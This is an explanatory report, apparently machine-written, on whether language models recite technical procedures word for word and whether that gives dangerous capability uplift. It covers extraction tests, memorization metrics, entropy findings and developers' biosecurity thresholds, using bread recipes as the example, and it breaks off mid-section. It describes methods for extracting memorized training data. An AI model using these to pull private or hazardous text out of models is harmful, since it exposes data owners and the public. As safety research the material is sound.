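# Verbatim recall of technical procedures and its role in dangerous capability uplift

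## What do verbatim recall, low-entropy text and capability uplift mean?

Large language models are computer programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a text. Their developers train them on large collections of documents, including scientific papers, books and online discussions, and the models sometimes reproduce passages from those documents word for word. Much of the research on this behaviour grew out of concern for copyright and privacy, but there is also a safety concern. Some of the documents describe technical procedures, a few of which are dangerous. The argument is that a model able to recite such a text may give a capability to someone who would otherwise lack it, and that developers could prevent this by deleting the text from the training data.

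*Verbatim recall* is when a model reproduces a passage from a known text token for token. *Low-entropy text* is text whose next word is easy to predict from the words before it. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have had.

### The probability of a passage

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. After "Preheat the", nearly all the probability falls on "oven", while after "Preheat the oven to" it is spread over a handful of temperatures. To write, the model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers used in this calculation, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that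 come next in the training documents.

A model reproduces a passage exactly only if every pick comes out right. The probability of the passage is therefore a product, in which each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. For three tokens a, b and c:

P(a, b, c) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b)

The upright bar means "given". Mathematicians call this the chain rule. Each factor depends on the earlier tokens, so the rule holds even when the tokens are not independent.

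Small differences in the probability of each token make a large difference to the chance of reproducing a whole passage. If each token in a 50-token passage, a few lines of a recipe, has probability 0.99, the chance of getting all fifty right is 0.99 to the fiftieth power, or about 60%. At 0.9 per token it is about 0.5%, and at 0.5 it is less than one in a quadrillion. The chance also falls as the passage gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that for 100 tokens at 0.9 each, it is only 0.0027%.

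In real passages, and especially in procedures, some tokens are much easier to predict than others. A bread recipe has fixed wording that recurs across many documents ("knead until smooth and elastic"), and it has specific details, the quantities, materials and conditions that distinguish it from other recipes. Suppose that 45 of the 50 tokens are fixed wording, which the model gets right with probability 0.99 each, and five are details that it can only guess, with probability 0.2 each. The model would get all the fixed wording right 64% of the time, but the whole passage right only about once in 5,000 attempts. So a model that writes recipes fluently can still be very unlikely to recite a particular one. If it has learned that recipe, including the details, all 50 tokens may have a probability of 0.99, and the chance of reciting the whole passage returns to 60%.

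### Entropy and perplexity

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. Its formula, in bits, is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each token's probability and the sum covers all possible next tokens. If eight oven temperatures are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If "oven" has probability 0.99 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

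Perplexity measures how well a model predicted the text that actually followed, with lower values meaning better prediction. It is calculated by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens, then exponentiating the result. This is the same as dividing one by the geometric mean of those probabilities. A passage has a perplexity of about 1.01 if every token had a probability of 0.99, and about 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9. At 0.5 the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. Perplexity can be high even when entropy is low, because a model can confidently predict the wrong tokens.

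Perplexity is an average, so it can hide variation within a passage. The uneven bread recipe above looks very predictable, with a perplexity of about 1.19, but the model almost never gets the whole passage right.

The predictability of a text always depends on who or what is predicting it. A string of random digits is hard for any newcomer to predict, but a model that met the same string thousands of times in training could predict each digit with near certainty. Its perplexity on the string would be low even though the string is not formulaic. Low perplexity can thus be a consequence of recall as well as a cause of it. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses perplexity as one predictor of memorization but notes that it is the only factor considered that relates to the model's behaviour. The paper also measures compressibility, meaning how far a standard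 coding scheme can shorten the text, which does not depend on any model's training. Showing that formulaic text is easier to recall requires a measure that is independent of training, such as compressibility, or at least a model that has never seen the text.

### Testing for recall

In the standard completion test, researchers take a passage they know is in the training data, give the model the first k tokens, and check whether its next k tokens match the original. Prashanth and colleagues use k = 32, and Cooper and colleagues use k = 50. A match counts as extraction, which means getting a model to output a passage that is demonstrably in its training data.

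The classic version of the test takes the model's most probable token at every step and checks whether the result matches the passage. Cooper and colleagues compute the probability that the model produces the exact continuation, and count a passage as extracted if that probability is at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand. For a 50-token passage, this requires a typical token probability of about 0.87. The two versions can disagree. If the right token always has probability 0.6, it is always the model's top choice, so the passage passes the classic test. But a model that samples tokens from the same probabilities would produce all 50 correctly less than once in a hundred billion attempts.

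A failed test is weak evidence that a model has not stored a text. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri et al., 2023) explains that tests of this kind detect only what known methods can bring out, so they underestimate what a model has stored. A successful test is limited too, because the tester already has the document and types in its opening, which someone who needs the document may not be able to do. This limit matters more for safety than for copyright.

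Exact matching also fails if a single comma changes. Near-verbatim recall, where the output differs from the known text by only a few small edits, needs a looser test. The usual one, described in the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), counts the edits needed to turn the output into the target, divides by the length, and accepts anything under a chosen threshold. This works well enough for copyright, but it is awkward for procedures because all edits of the same size count alike. Changing "7 g of yeast" to "70 g of yeast" counts the same as adding a stray comma, although only the extra zero ruins the bread.

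None of these tests shows why the output matches. A model can continue "1, 2, 3, 4" perfectly without having stored any document that contains the sequence, and it can probably finish "let the dough rise until doubled in" in much the same way. To measure the effect of training on a text, *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) defines counterfactual memorization as a model's expected accuracy on the text when it was in the training data, minus the expected accuracy when it was not. Accuracy here is the share of tokens the model guesses correctly given the true preceding text.

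To estimate the difference, the researchers trained 400 small models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents. Roughly 100 models were therefore trained on any given document and the other 300 were not, and the researchers compared the two groups' average accuracy on it. If models trained on a certain recipe predict 95% of its tokens correctly and models not trained on it predict 90%, the score is 0.05, and most of the apparent recall is general skill with recipes. If the figures are 80% and 30%, the score is 0.50, and the models learned something from that particular document.

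A model may recite a recipe flawlessly even when the document containing it has a score near zero. If a hundred near-copies of the recipe remain in the data, removing one changes almost nothing. The score measures the effect of including one particular document, so it roughly predicts what deleting that document would do. Computing it requires retraining the model hundreds of times, which is impractical for a large commercial model. As Hartmann and colleagues note, the result also describes the average behavior of a training method rather than any single model.

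Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a substitute that takes less computation and needs only the model itself. An ending may be probable after its true beginning because it is common everywhere or because that beginning points to it. To distinguish these cases, they divide the ending's probability after its true beginning by its average probability after many unrelated beginnings drawn from the training data. The ratio is low for a stock phrase and high for an ending that belongs to one text.

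Verbatim recall concerns wording, but models also learn facts and methods, which they can express in words that no document contains. For example, a model may know that salt slows fermentation and explain it differently each time. Hartmann and colleagues observe that a correct answer to a factual question does not show whether the model remembered it, reasoned its way to it or guessed it.

### Uplift

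Uplift compares people with and without a model, much as counterfactual memorization compares models with and without a document. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, and expresses it as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. If 20 of 100 novices bake an acceptable loaf with cookbooks and web search, and 30 of 100 do so when they also have a model, the ratio is 1.5.

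Ratios can mislead when few people succeed unaided. Going from one success to five gives a ratio of 5 but adds only four successes, compared with ten for the bakers above. If nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, but a zero in a small trial may be bad luck, so the raw counts are useful too. They also want every study to include a third group, the model working alone. This is useful here because if a model recites a complete procedure and the person merely copies it out, the person with the model should do about as well as the model alone.

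The word "without" hides a choice. Developers have made it differently:

- OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares a model with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.
- Amazon, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, compares it with other publicly available research or tools. (The Forum is an industry body of large AI developers.)
- *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the comparison group used another AI model, Kimi K3.

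The same model can show little uplift against one of these baselines and a lot against another. If each generation of models helps novices slightly more than the last, uplift over the previous generation stays small every time, while uplift over the tools of 2021 keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline can hide this cumulative increase, but also that a fixed year may become too rigid as the world changes, and it leaves the question open.

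Studies also differ in who receives the help and how much help they consider too much. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends separate figures for different user groups and levels of expertise, because a lone novice mainly gains information, while a state programme already has plenty and may gain relatively little. Companies set their thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one such framework for never defining "material".

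Developers measure capability uplift for biological and chemical weapons in particular, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two main reasons for the company's focus on biology. An attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper, more standardized laboratory supplies have lowered material barriers that used to offer some passive protection. Such barriers remain for nuclear weapons, which OpenAI notes require classified expertise and fissile material. OpenAI therefore builds its safeguards principally against biological and chemical threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one of its thresholds at systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

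OpenAI wrote its framework to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers risks that include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also test some models before release.

### The four claims inside the worry

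With these terms in place, the worry about recited procedures comes apart into four claims:

1. Procedures are formulaic.
2. Formulaic text is recalled.
3. Recall gives uplift.
4. Deletion removes the uplift.

Each can fail separately. Procedures may be formulaic only in their fixed wording, while their specific details are as unpredictable as any other published text. A person would need to get those details from the model, so the formulaic part could be the part they don't need.

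A model may produce formulaic text word for word without recalling any document, because general familiarity with the genre is enough. Or models may recite formulaic passages mainly because they appear many times in the training data, in which case the main cause would be repetition rather than predictability.

Recall may add nothing for a person who could have found the same page with a search engine. The page may also lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that written instructions omit or cannot convey. Developers' thresholds differ in how much they emphasize written instructions. OpenAI lists step-by-step guidance with specific parameters among the examples for its lowest tier of chemical and biological capability, and puts successful expert-level troubleshooting in the tier above. The Frontier Model Forum counts procedural instruction alongside troubleshooting, if it meaningfully reduces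 the expertise, resources or time that a low-skilled actor needs.

Deletion can mean data filtering, which removes documents before training, or unlearning, which changes a model afterwards. Either may remove a text but leave its paraphrases, or leave enough general knowledge for the model to work out an equivalent. Deletion could also reduce uplift for reasons unrelated to recall, because a model that has lost a whole subject can no longer explain it or help when something goes wrong. A drop in uplift after deletion would therefore not prove that the uplift came from verbatim recall.

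## Are predictable texts more likely to be reproduced word for word?

Language models reproduce predictable text more often than unpredictable text. Yet in some experiments, predictable strings take longer to learn, and documents full of rare words have the largest effect on a model. Both findings can be right, because a model can often produce a predictable passage without having stored it.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

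A passage can come out word for word for quite different reasons, and Prashanth and colleagues sorted reproduced passages accordingly. They worked with Pythia, a family of open-weight models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. All the models learned from the same documents in the same order, a large collection called the Pile, after the developers had removed duplicate documents. Because this training data is public, researchers could list every passage that passes the 32-token completion test. Prashanth and colleagues compared that list with a random 3% of the Pile, and they distinguished three cases:

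- *Recitation* is the reproduction of a passage with at least six copies in the data, such as a software licence or a Bible verse. These passages survive the removal of duplicate documents because they recur inside documents that otherwise differ.
- *Reconstruction* is the reproduction of a passage with fewer copies that repeats itself or counts upwards, like a numbered list of chapters. Such a passage has only one logical continuation, so a model can complete it without ever having met it.
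- *Recollection* covers the rest, meaning passages with few copies and no such template.

Recitation makes up most of the reproduced text at every model size. Recollection grows fastest, from 4.49% of cases in the smallest model to 11.34% in the largest. Reconstruction barely grows, which suggests that even the smallest models have learned to continue simple patterns.

The model was far more likely to reproduce passages with low perplexity than passages with high perplexity. The link was strongest for rare passages. Among passages with many copies, perplexity no longer predicted which ones the model reproduced.

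Passages with predictable endings were more likely to be reproduced word for word in all three categories. Passages with unpredictable openings were also more likely to be reproduced, except in the reconstruction category. The researchers think an unusual opening helps because it often occurs in only one place, so it identifies the text that follows. For example, "Preheat the oven" begins thousands of recipes, but "Aunt Marta's Tuesday loaf" may begin only one.

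However, recall itself lowers perplexity, so low perplexity may partly be a result of recall rather than a cause. Recall does not affect compressibility, and Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* that the same study found no significant pattern for that measure.

### The Entropy-Memorization Law

Huang and colleagues suspected that single passages are too short to measure reliably, so they measured large groups of passages instead. An earlier version of their paper, *Entropy-Memorization Law* (2025), gave the resulting pattern its name. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) summarizes the pattern as "simpler, lower-entropy data is more easily memorized", which is the usual interpretation.

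The main experiment used OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 300,000 passages from its training data. The researchers gave the model the first 100 tokens of each passage and counted the edits needed to turn the next 50 tokens it generated into the true ending. This count was the passage's score, ranging from 0 for a perfect copy to 50 when almost nothing matched. They set aside passages whose ending largely copied the opening. Then they pooled the true endings with the same score and calculated the entropy of the token frequencies in each pool.

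The entropy rose almost linearly with the number of edits. The fitted line runs from about 3.7 bits for perfect copies to about 11 bits for the worst matches, with a correlation of 0.945. For most other models, the correlation was between 0.92 and 0.97, though for one version of OpenLlama it was 0.81.

The law supports the common reading less strongly than these numbers suggest, because it describes pools of passages, and the correlation for individual passages was only about 0.6. Huang and colleagues accept that their method cannot predict whether a model will reproduce a given passage, so a developer could not use it to identify the one recipe at risk.

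The entropy in the law also ignores word order. Scrambling all the words in a recipe would leave its entropy unchanged but make it much harder to predict. The law's entropy is closer to a measure of vocabulary range, and the perfect copies used only about a thousand different tokens, a fiftieth of what the model has available. When the researchers switched to a standard compression program, which does use word order, the correlation vanished or turned negative (−0.26 for OLMo-2 and −0.69 for OpenLlama). Pool size may also explain part of the law, because near-perfect copies are much rarer than poor matches, and a smaller pool of passages has room for fewer different tokens.

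The pattern also appears in text that the model cannot have stored. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with LiveBench questions published too late to be in OLMo-2's training data, and the correlation was 0.965. The model reproduced few of these passages almost perfectly, and those had very low entropy. In one example, it continued a table of zeros with more zeros. The law therefore partly reflects how easily a model can guess a text.

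The correlation was also weaker, at 0.75, for passages on genetics and biomedical research, the field closest to the safety concern. The researchers suspect that the field's Latin-derived compound words are the reason.

### One opening, many endings

A different notion of entropy appears in *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which deals with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Suppose that the same opening occurs many times in the data with different endings. The best that any predictor can do is always to give the most common ending, so it succeeds only as often as that ending occurs. Averaged over all openings r, the lowest possible failure rate is

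R = Σ P(r) × (1 − max P(s | r))

where P(r) is how often the opening occurs and max P(s | r) is the share of its most common ending. If "leave the dough to rise for" continues with "one hour" in 40 recipes out of 100, no model that sees only those words can complete more than 40% of the recipes correctly.

This result supports the idea that less varied endings are easier to reproduce, but a text with less varied endings need not be formulaic. A string of random digits after a unique heading has only one possible ending, so the ceiling on its reproduction is 100%. The theorem sets only that ceiling and does not show that a model will learn the digits. Li and colleagues expect less reproduction when a passage has very many similar neighbours, because too many endings compete, and also when it has very few, because the model may get too little training on similar text.

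The standard wording in a procedure is a poor prompt for its specific details. Thousands of bread recipes, for example, use the same words before the quantity of flour but give different quantities. A distinctive title or an unusual earlier step narrows the possibilities.

### Random strings and rare words

If a model already predicts a text well, its ability to reproduce the text reveals little about how easy that text is to store. To study storage on its own, Speicher, Khan and colleagues trained models on strings of random letters in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024). Each letter is independent of the ones before it, so a model can only guess from overall letter frequencies or memorise the string. The strings were 1,024 letters long, with alphabets of 2 to 26 letters, and the models trained on each string 100 times.

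The models learned in two phases. They first learned which letters occur and guessed among them, which gives the right answer half the time with two letters and about 4% of the time with 26. This phase took about eight passes for a Pythia model with a billion parameters. The models then learned which letter belongs at each position, and the order of accuracy reversed, with the strings of 13 and 26 letters reaching perfect accuracy first. After all 100 passes, two of the three main models had still not reached perfect accuracy on the strings with two and four letters.

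Speicher and colleagues made strings easier to guess by using the letter "a" more often while keeping all 26 letters. These strings were slower to memorize, so lower entropy, rather than a smaller alphabet, caused the slowdown.

Álvarez Lucendo's master's thesis, *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, proposes as a possible explanation that the speed of memorization depends on how hard a sequence is to identify from its context rather than on how much information it contains. In a two-letter string of this length, any run of three letters appears about 128 times, followed by different letters, so a model has to look further back to find its place. With 26 letters, most runs of three occur only once. Formulaic prose may pose a similar difficulty, since "mix until just combined" could come from many recipes.

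Random strings are an extreme case, and the models saw them far more often than most documents. Real text also has grammar and conventions that a model can learn from other documents. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore measured storage in ordinary text. They compared the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

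bits memorized = log₂ (probability from the trained model ÷ probability from the reference model)

The score is zero if the reference model does at least as well as the trained model. A passage that is easy for both models scores close to zero, however reliably the trained model reproduces it.

Morris and colleagues applied this to a small, 20-million-parameter model trained on about 65,000 deduplicated passages of English web text. The passages with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. Seventeen of the top twenty contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. The rare words here were mostly foreign writing in an English collection, and a large model might treat specialist technical terms differently.

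Prashanth and colleagues, by contrast, found that a passage with few copies in the training data was more likely to be reproduced if it contained no rare tokens.

### Different measures, opposite answers

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, produced this kind of contradiction inside a single experiment. They invented a language with a simple grammar and low entropy, so that some strings occurred much more often than others, and trained Mistral-7B on it. To the same training runs they applied three measures based on the model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity:

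- The recollection measure counts a string as memorized once its loss falls below a fixed value, here 0.2. That corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.82.
- The counterfactual measure counts it once its loss is lower than in a model trained equally long without that string.
- The contextual measure is stricter. The loss must fall below the best value that a model trained without the string reaches at any point.

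The researchers tracked a common string, a less common one and a rare one. By the recollection measure, the model memorized the common string first, after 6 passes over the data, and the other two after 10 and 12. By the counterfactual and contextual measures, it memorized the rare string first and the common one last. A common string shares more of its grammatical rules with other strings, so a model learns much of it from them even when that string is missing from the data. The loss on a common string therefore has to fall further before the drop can be attributed to training on that string.

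The measures also gave opposite results for whole languages. When the model had learned each language best, the recollection measure classified almost every string in the low-entropy language as memorized and none in a high-entropy one. The other two measures classified nearly all strings in the high-entropy language as memorized, but only some in the low-entropy one. The order of individual strings varied between languages, with one exception to the usual pattern, but the measures also disagreed about when memorization begins in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali text.

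### What can be reproduced and what had to be stored

Separating the two questions mostly resolves the contradictions. Recollection and exact completion show whether a model can reproduce a text. The counterfactual and contextual measures, and Morris and colleagues' bit count, estimate how much the model had to store from that text to reproduce it.

A calculation with three 32-token passages from bread recipes shows how much the answers can differ. The probabilities are invented, and each one applies to every token in its passage.

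| Passage | Token probability without the document | Token probability with the document | Chance of producing all 32 tokens | Bits stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock instructions | 0.98 | 0.99 | 72% | 0.5 |
| Unusual recipe, partly learned | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.08% | 45 |
| Unusual recipe, fully learned | 0.30 | 0.99 | 72% | 55 |

The model is equally likely to recite the stock instructions and the fully learned recipe, but it stored over a hundred times more information about the recipe. It almost never reproduces the partly learned recipe in full, yet it stored nearly as much information about that recipe as about the fully learned one. This is probably why rare words can make exact reproduction less likely but also increase the amount of information stored. A single unlearned token is enough to prevent an exact match, while everything the model learned about the passage still adds to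 the total in bits.

The results for random strings also fit this explanation. In that experiment, predictability gives the model almost no help, so the model has to store the strings, and low entropy does not make them easier to store. In ordinary text, predictability can help so much that the model has little left to store.

### Texts completed before the model has seen them

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) found direct evidence that a model can reproduce text it has not stored. They sampled a million random passages from the Pile, and the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced about 9,000 of them by their test. Nearly all of the reproduced passages they examined were frequent in the data. The other 6% seemed so rare that the model might have learned them from a single encounter.

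The researchers read through this 6% and sorted it into four patterns:

| Pattern | Share of the rare cases | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard text whose variable parts usually appear in the prompt |
| Variation | 21% | A common text with small changes in spacing, punctuation or wording |
| Induction | 17% | A number sequence or a repeating pattern |
| Composition | 8% | Frequent elements combined by a rule that the prompt makes clear |

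Many of the templates are computer code, where a programmer writes almost the same lines for every new variable. The prompt supplies the variable's name and the model fills in the rest. A bread recipe is similar if it lists the ingredients and then tells the reader to combine them in order.

Pythia's developers saved copies of the model throughout training, so Huang, Yang and Potts could give the same prompt to copies from before the model reached the passage in question. These earlier copies could already produce the passage or a close variant. The model had either been trained on a near-copy elsewhere or generated the text from general patterns, but a standard extraction test would still count the passage as memorized. The developers of Apertus, an open-weight model, leave low-entropy text out of their memorization test. Retraining a model without a document addresses the problem more directly.

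Even when a model has memorized a passage, it produces some of the tokens by ordinary prediction. Huang, Yang and Potts inserted new texts into the training data until the model could recite them. They then replaced the model's internal representation of one prompt token at a time with one from an unrelated text. This should change any recited token that depends on the stored link to the prompt. Only some of the tokens changed, and the model predicted the others from the words just before them.

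*Guess or Recall?*, by Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, casts doubt on recollection as a category. The researchers trained small image-recognition networks to sort passages using only the Pythia models' attention weights, the numbers that set how much a model draws on each earlier token. With the categories of Prashanth and colleagues, the networks scored 64.7 out of 100 on their worst category and often confused recollection with the other kinds. The worst-category score rose to 89.0 with a simpler scheme that separates passages the model can largely guess from the prompt, passages it recalls and passages it does not reproduce. Fewer categories make the task easier, but the simpler scheme still scored better after a correction for this.

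The largest model relied mostly on the early stages of its computation to guess text and on the final stages to recall it. Dentan and colleagues conclude that models may only appear to learn a passage word for word from a few copies. Their evidence comes from one family of models and covers only attention, one of the two main components of such a model.

The question isn't fully settled. Prashanth and colleagues found that recollected passages with more near-copies in the data were no easier to reproduce, and were sometimes harder. They should have been easier if they were just variants of common texts. The researchers suggest that large models learn the small differences between similar texts, such as several translations of the same psalm.

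### The effects of duplication, model size and predictability

Duplication matters most for text that a model can reproduce only by storing it. Huang, Yang and Potts found that 94% of the reproduced passages in their sample occurred at least once per 5 million training examples, or about 20 times in the full data. They also showed models a new text once. With 128 passages per training step, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite at most about 12 tokens of it, well short of the 32 that the usual test requires. Models recited more when each step had fewer passages, but Pythia's actual training used 1,024 per step, which should make learning from a single encounter even harder. The effect of extra copies seems to level off. Prashanth and colleagues found that each additional copy matters for a rare passage, but that copies beyond the sixth make little difference.

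When training data contains no duplicates, extracting a passage from a model can stop depending on whether the model stored it. As Morris and colleagues trained their small models on more distinct passages, the share the models could complete fell until it matched the share for passages they had never seen, which means that all the remaining successes came from general skill at predicting text.

Larger models need fewer copies to memorize a text. A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters could recite longer stretches of a new text after 20 exposures than one with 160 million after 40. This advantage comes partly from better storage and partly from better guessing, and the growth of recollection from 4.49% to 11.34% may reflect either. Training also matters, since later versions of the same model learned longer passages than earlier ones from the same number of copies. The largest models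 in these experiments have 13 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, so current systems may well need even fewer copies.

The more predictable a text is, the less a model has to store. To isolate this effect, Huang, Yang and Potts shuffled the tokens of ordinary texts and trained models on both versions equally often. The models recited longer stretches of the ordinary texts in all but one comparison. But among the texts they memorized, perplexity fell faster for the shuffled ones. The models learned more from each encounter with the shuffled texts, as in the random-string experiments, but still recited less of them because their perplexity had started much higher.

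Predictability therefore helps a model mainly with the stock wording of a bread recipe, which a capable model could produce without having seen the recipe. If the recipe calls for 430 g of flour and a 14-hour rise, a model is very unlikely to guess both numbers. It has to learn them from the recipe or its copies, and it needs something distinctive in the prompt to retrieve them.

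## Are technical procedures among the texts that models reproduce?

Models reproduce long passages of computer code and configuration files, which are one kind of technical procedure. There seems to be no published measurement of word-for-word recall for laboratory protocols, the methods sections of scientific papers or equipment manuals. The evidence on those texts is indirect, and the closest evidence concerns medical guidelines and cooking recipes.

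### Licences, code and web pages

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reports that early extraction studies, beginning with one by Carlini and colleagues in 2021, recovered people's contact details and entire news articles. Later studies found more routine material. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives examples of passages that every model in one comparison, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, including the standard wording of a software licence and a stretch of program code. Among the heavily duplicated passages that Pythia reproduces verbatim, Prashanth and colleagues found that the prose was mostly website boilerplate, religious liturgy, licences and other legal text, and the code was mostly standard parts of web pages.

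These lists don't include experimental procedures. That is only weak evidence that models fail to recall them, because the researchers were describing the bulk of the reproduced text, and protocols are probably a small share of any web-scale dataset.

These tests start from a known document. Aerni and colleagues instead asked chat models from 2024 for ordinary pieces of writing, such as letters, encyclopedia articles and tutorials. They searched ten terabytes of web text for strings of at least 50 characters that matched the output exactly. Such strings made up 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model. The share was at least three times as high for explanatory writing as for creative writing, and exceeded 27% for encyclopedia articles. Many of the shorter matches were stock phrases that two people could easily write independently, so the long matches are better evidence of recall.

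Tutorials are procedures, and some of the tutorials that models wrote contained very long matches to online text. In a tutorial on setting up a web server, one model reproduced 1,024 characters of code that already existed online. Aerni and colleagues examined the five longest matches in each model's tutorials, and all but one contained code or configuration files.

Code may be a special case, though. A configuration file often stops working if a single character is wrong, so people copy it unchanged. Someone who passes on a bread recipe is more likely to reword it and adjust the quantities.

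### Why average recall rates mislead

Books are much better studied than procedures, and studies of them show how unevenly a model recalls individual documents. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. They drew half of the books at random and chose the rest to include both famous and obscure titles. They tested overlapping passages from the beginning to the end of each book and calculated how much of the text was in passages the model could continue exactly.

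The results varied enormously with both the book and the model. This table gives the share of two novels that three models could continue word for word with a probability of at least 1%:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, could write out nearly all of *Harry Potter* in sequence from a few opening words. The researchers could extract about 49% of *The Alchemist*, one of the books drawn at random, from Llama, but only 4% to 6% from models of similar size by DeepSeek and Alibaba. All three models had both books in their training data.

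Llama 3.1 70B recalled only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the whole collection, yet it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Similarly, even if a model's average recall of scientific papers were low, it could still have memorized a particular protocol.

Fame seems to explain much of the variation. Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could still complete a few passages from one such book. These were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama, that probably appeared in many other places in its training data. A protocol that appears in one specialist paper is more like the less famous *Sandman Slim* than *Harry Potter*, so a model is probably less likely to reproduce it. But low recall in a test isn't proof of safety. The share of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*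 that Llama 3.1 70B could continue rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the researchers supplied more of the preceding text.

### Copies with small errors

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that researchers have also extracted book text from production models, the commercial systems that companies offer to the public. In their own experiments, they used open-weight models to measure how much recall an exact-match test misses. They counted a 50-token continuation as near-verbatim if at most five edits would turn it into the original.

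Allowing small edits raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57% on Wikipedia articles from the training data of OLMo 2, a fully open model with 32 billion parameters. The effect was larger for Llama 2 70B on a famous novel, *The Great Gatsby*, where 1,606 passages counted as extractable only when small edits were allowed. The model had no chance of producing four-fifths of those passages exactly. Passages from Wikipedia articles written after OLMo 2's training almost never passed the looser test, so it was still detecting recall.

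In the novel, the differences were typically in spelling, punctuation or the spacing around a dash, which a reader would hardly notice. Five edits in 50 tokens could do far more damage to a recipe, because they are enough to change the flour, water, yeast, temperature and baking time. Researchers therefore can't apply these rates to procedures without checking where the errors fall.

Short passages, by contrast, make recall look more common than it is. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by running the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. OLMo 2 completed about 7.5% of ten-token endings from Wikipedia articles in its training data, but also about 1.8% of those from articles published later. Roughly a quarter of the apparent recall was therefore ordinary prediction. Many stock phrases in procedures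 are no longer than ten tokens, so tests of whether models recall them need the same comparison.

This comparison can also reveal memorization that no user would ever see. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, the probabilities for unseen text were so low that even a one-in-a-billion-trillion chance of producing a passage could be evidence of memorization. The researchers therefore call a passage extractable only if the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts. This standard is more useful for judging the danger from recitation, because no one can follow instructions that the model never produces. The model may still draw on what it learned from the passage when it answers in other words.

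### Medical guidelines and recipes

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) report the closest measurement for technical documents in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*. They tested models that developers had trained further on medical text. They gave a model 50 tokens of a document, let it write up to 500 more, and checked whether the output contained 30 consecutive tokens of the original.

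| Model | Clinical guidelines | Full-text research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, before the medical training | 1.2% | 0.18% |
| Meditron 7B, the same model after it | 10.5% | 0.25% |
| Meditron 70B, a larger version | 21.8% | 0.41% |

The extra training made a large difference for guidelines but hardly any for research papers. The figures for papers are the closest thing available to a recall rate for published procedures, but they cover whole papers, not just methods sections.

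Even the high rates for guidelines overstate how much medicine the model could recite. Li and colleagues read 400 of the smaller Meditron's longer matches, each 50 tokens long, and 192 were the same disclaimer from a medical website. But some of the recalled text was useful. Across guidelines, abstracts and papers, they counted 118 matches about drugs, including medication instructions, and 39 about patient care. So models can recite technical instructions, at least after training focused on such documents.

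Only one study comes close to testing whether models reproduce existing recipes. Kvapil and Fajčík's *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models* (2025), which they describe as work in progress, had the open-weight model Mixtral write 20 recipes, from coleslaw to Thai green curry. Seven annotators then compared each one with 18 web recipes for the same dish, which took 148 hours in all.

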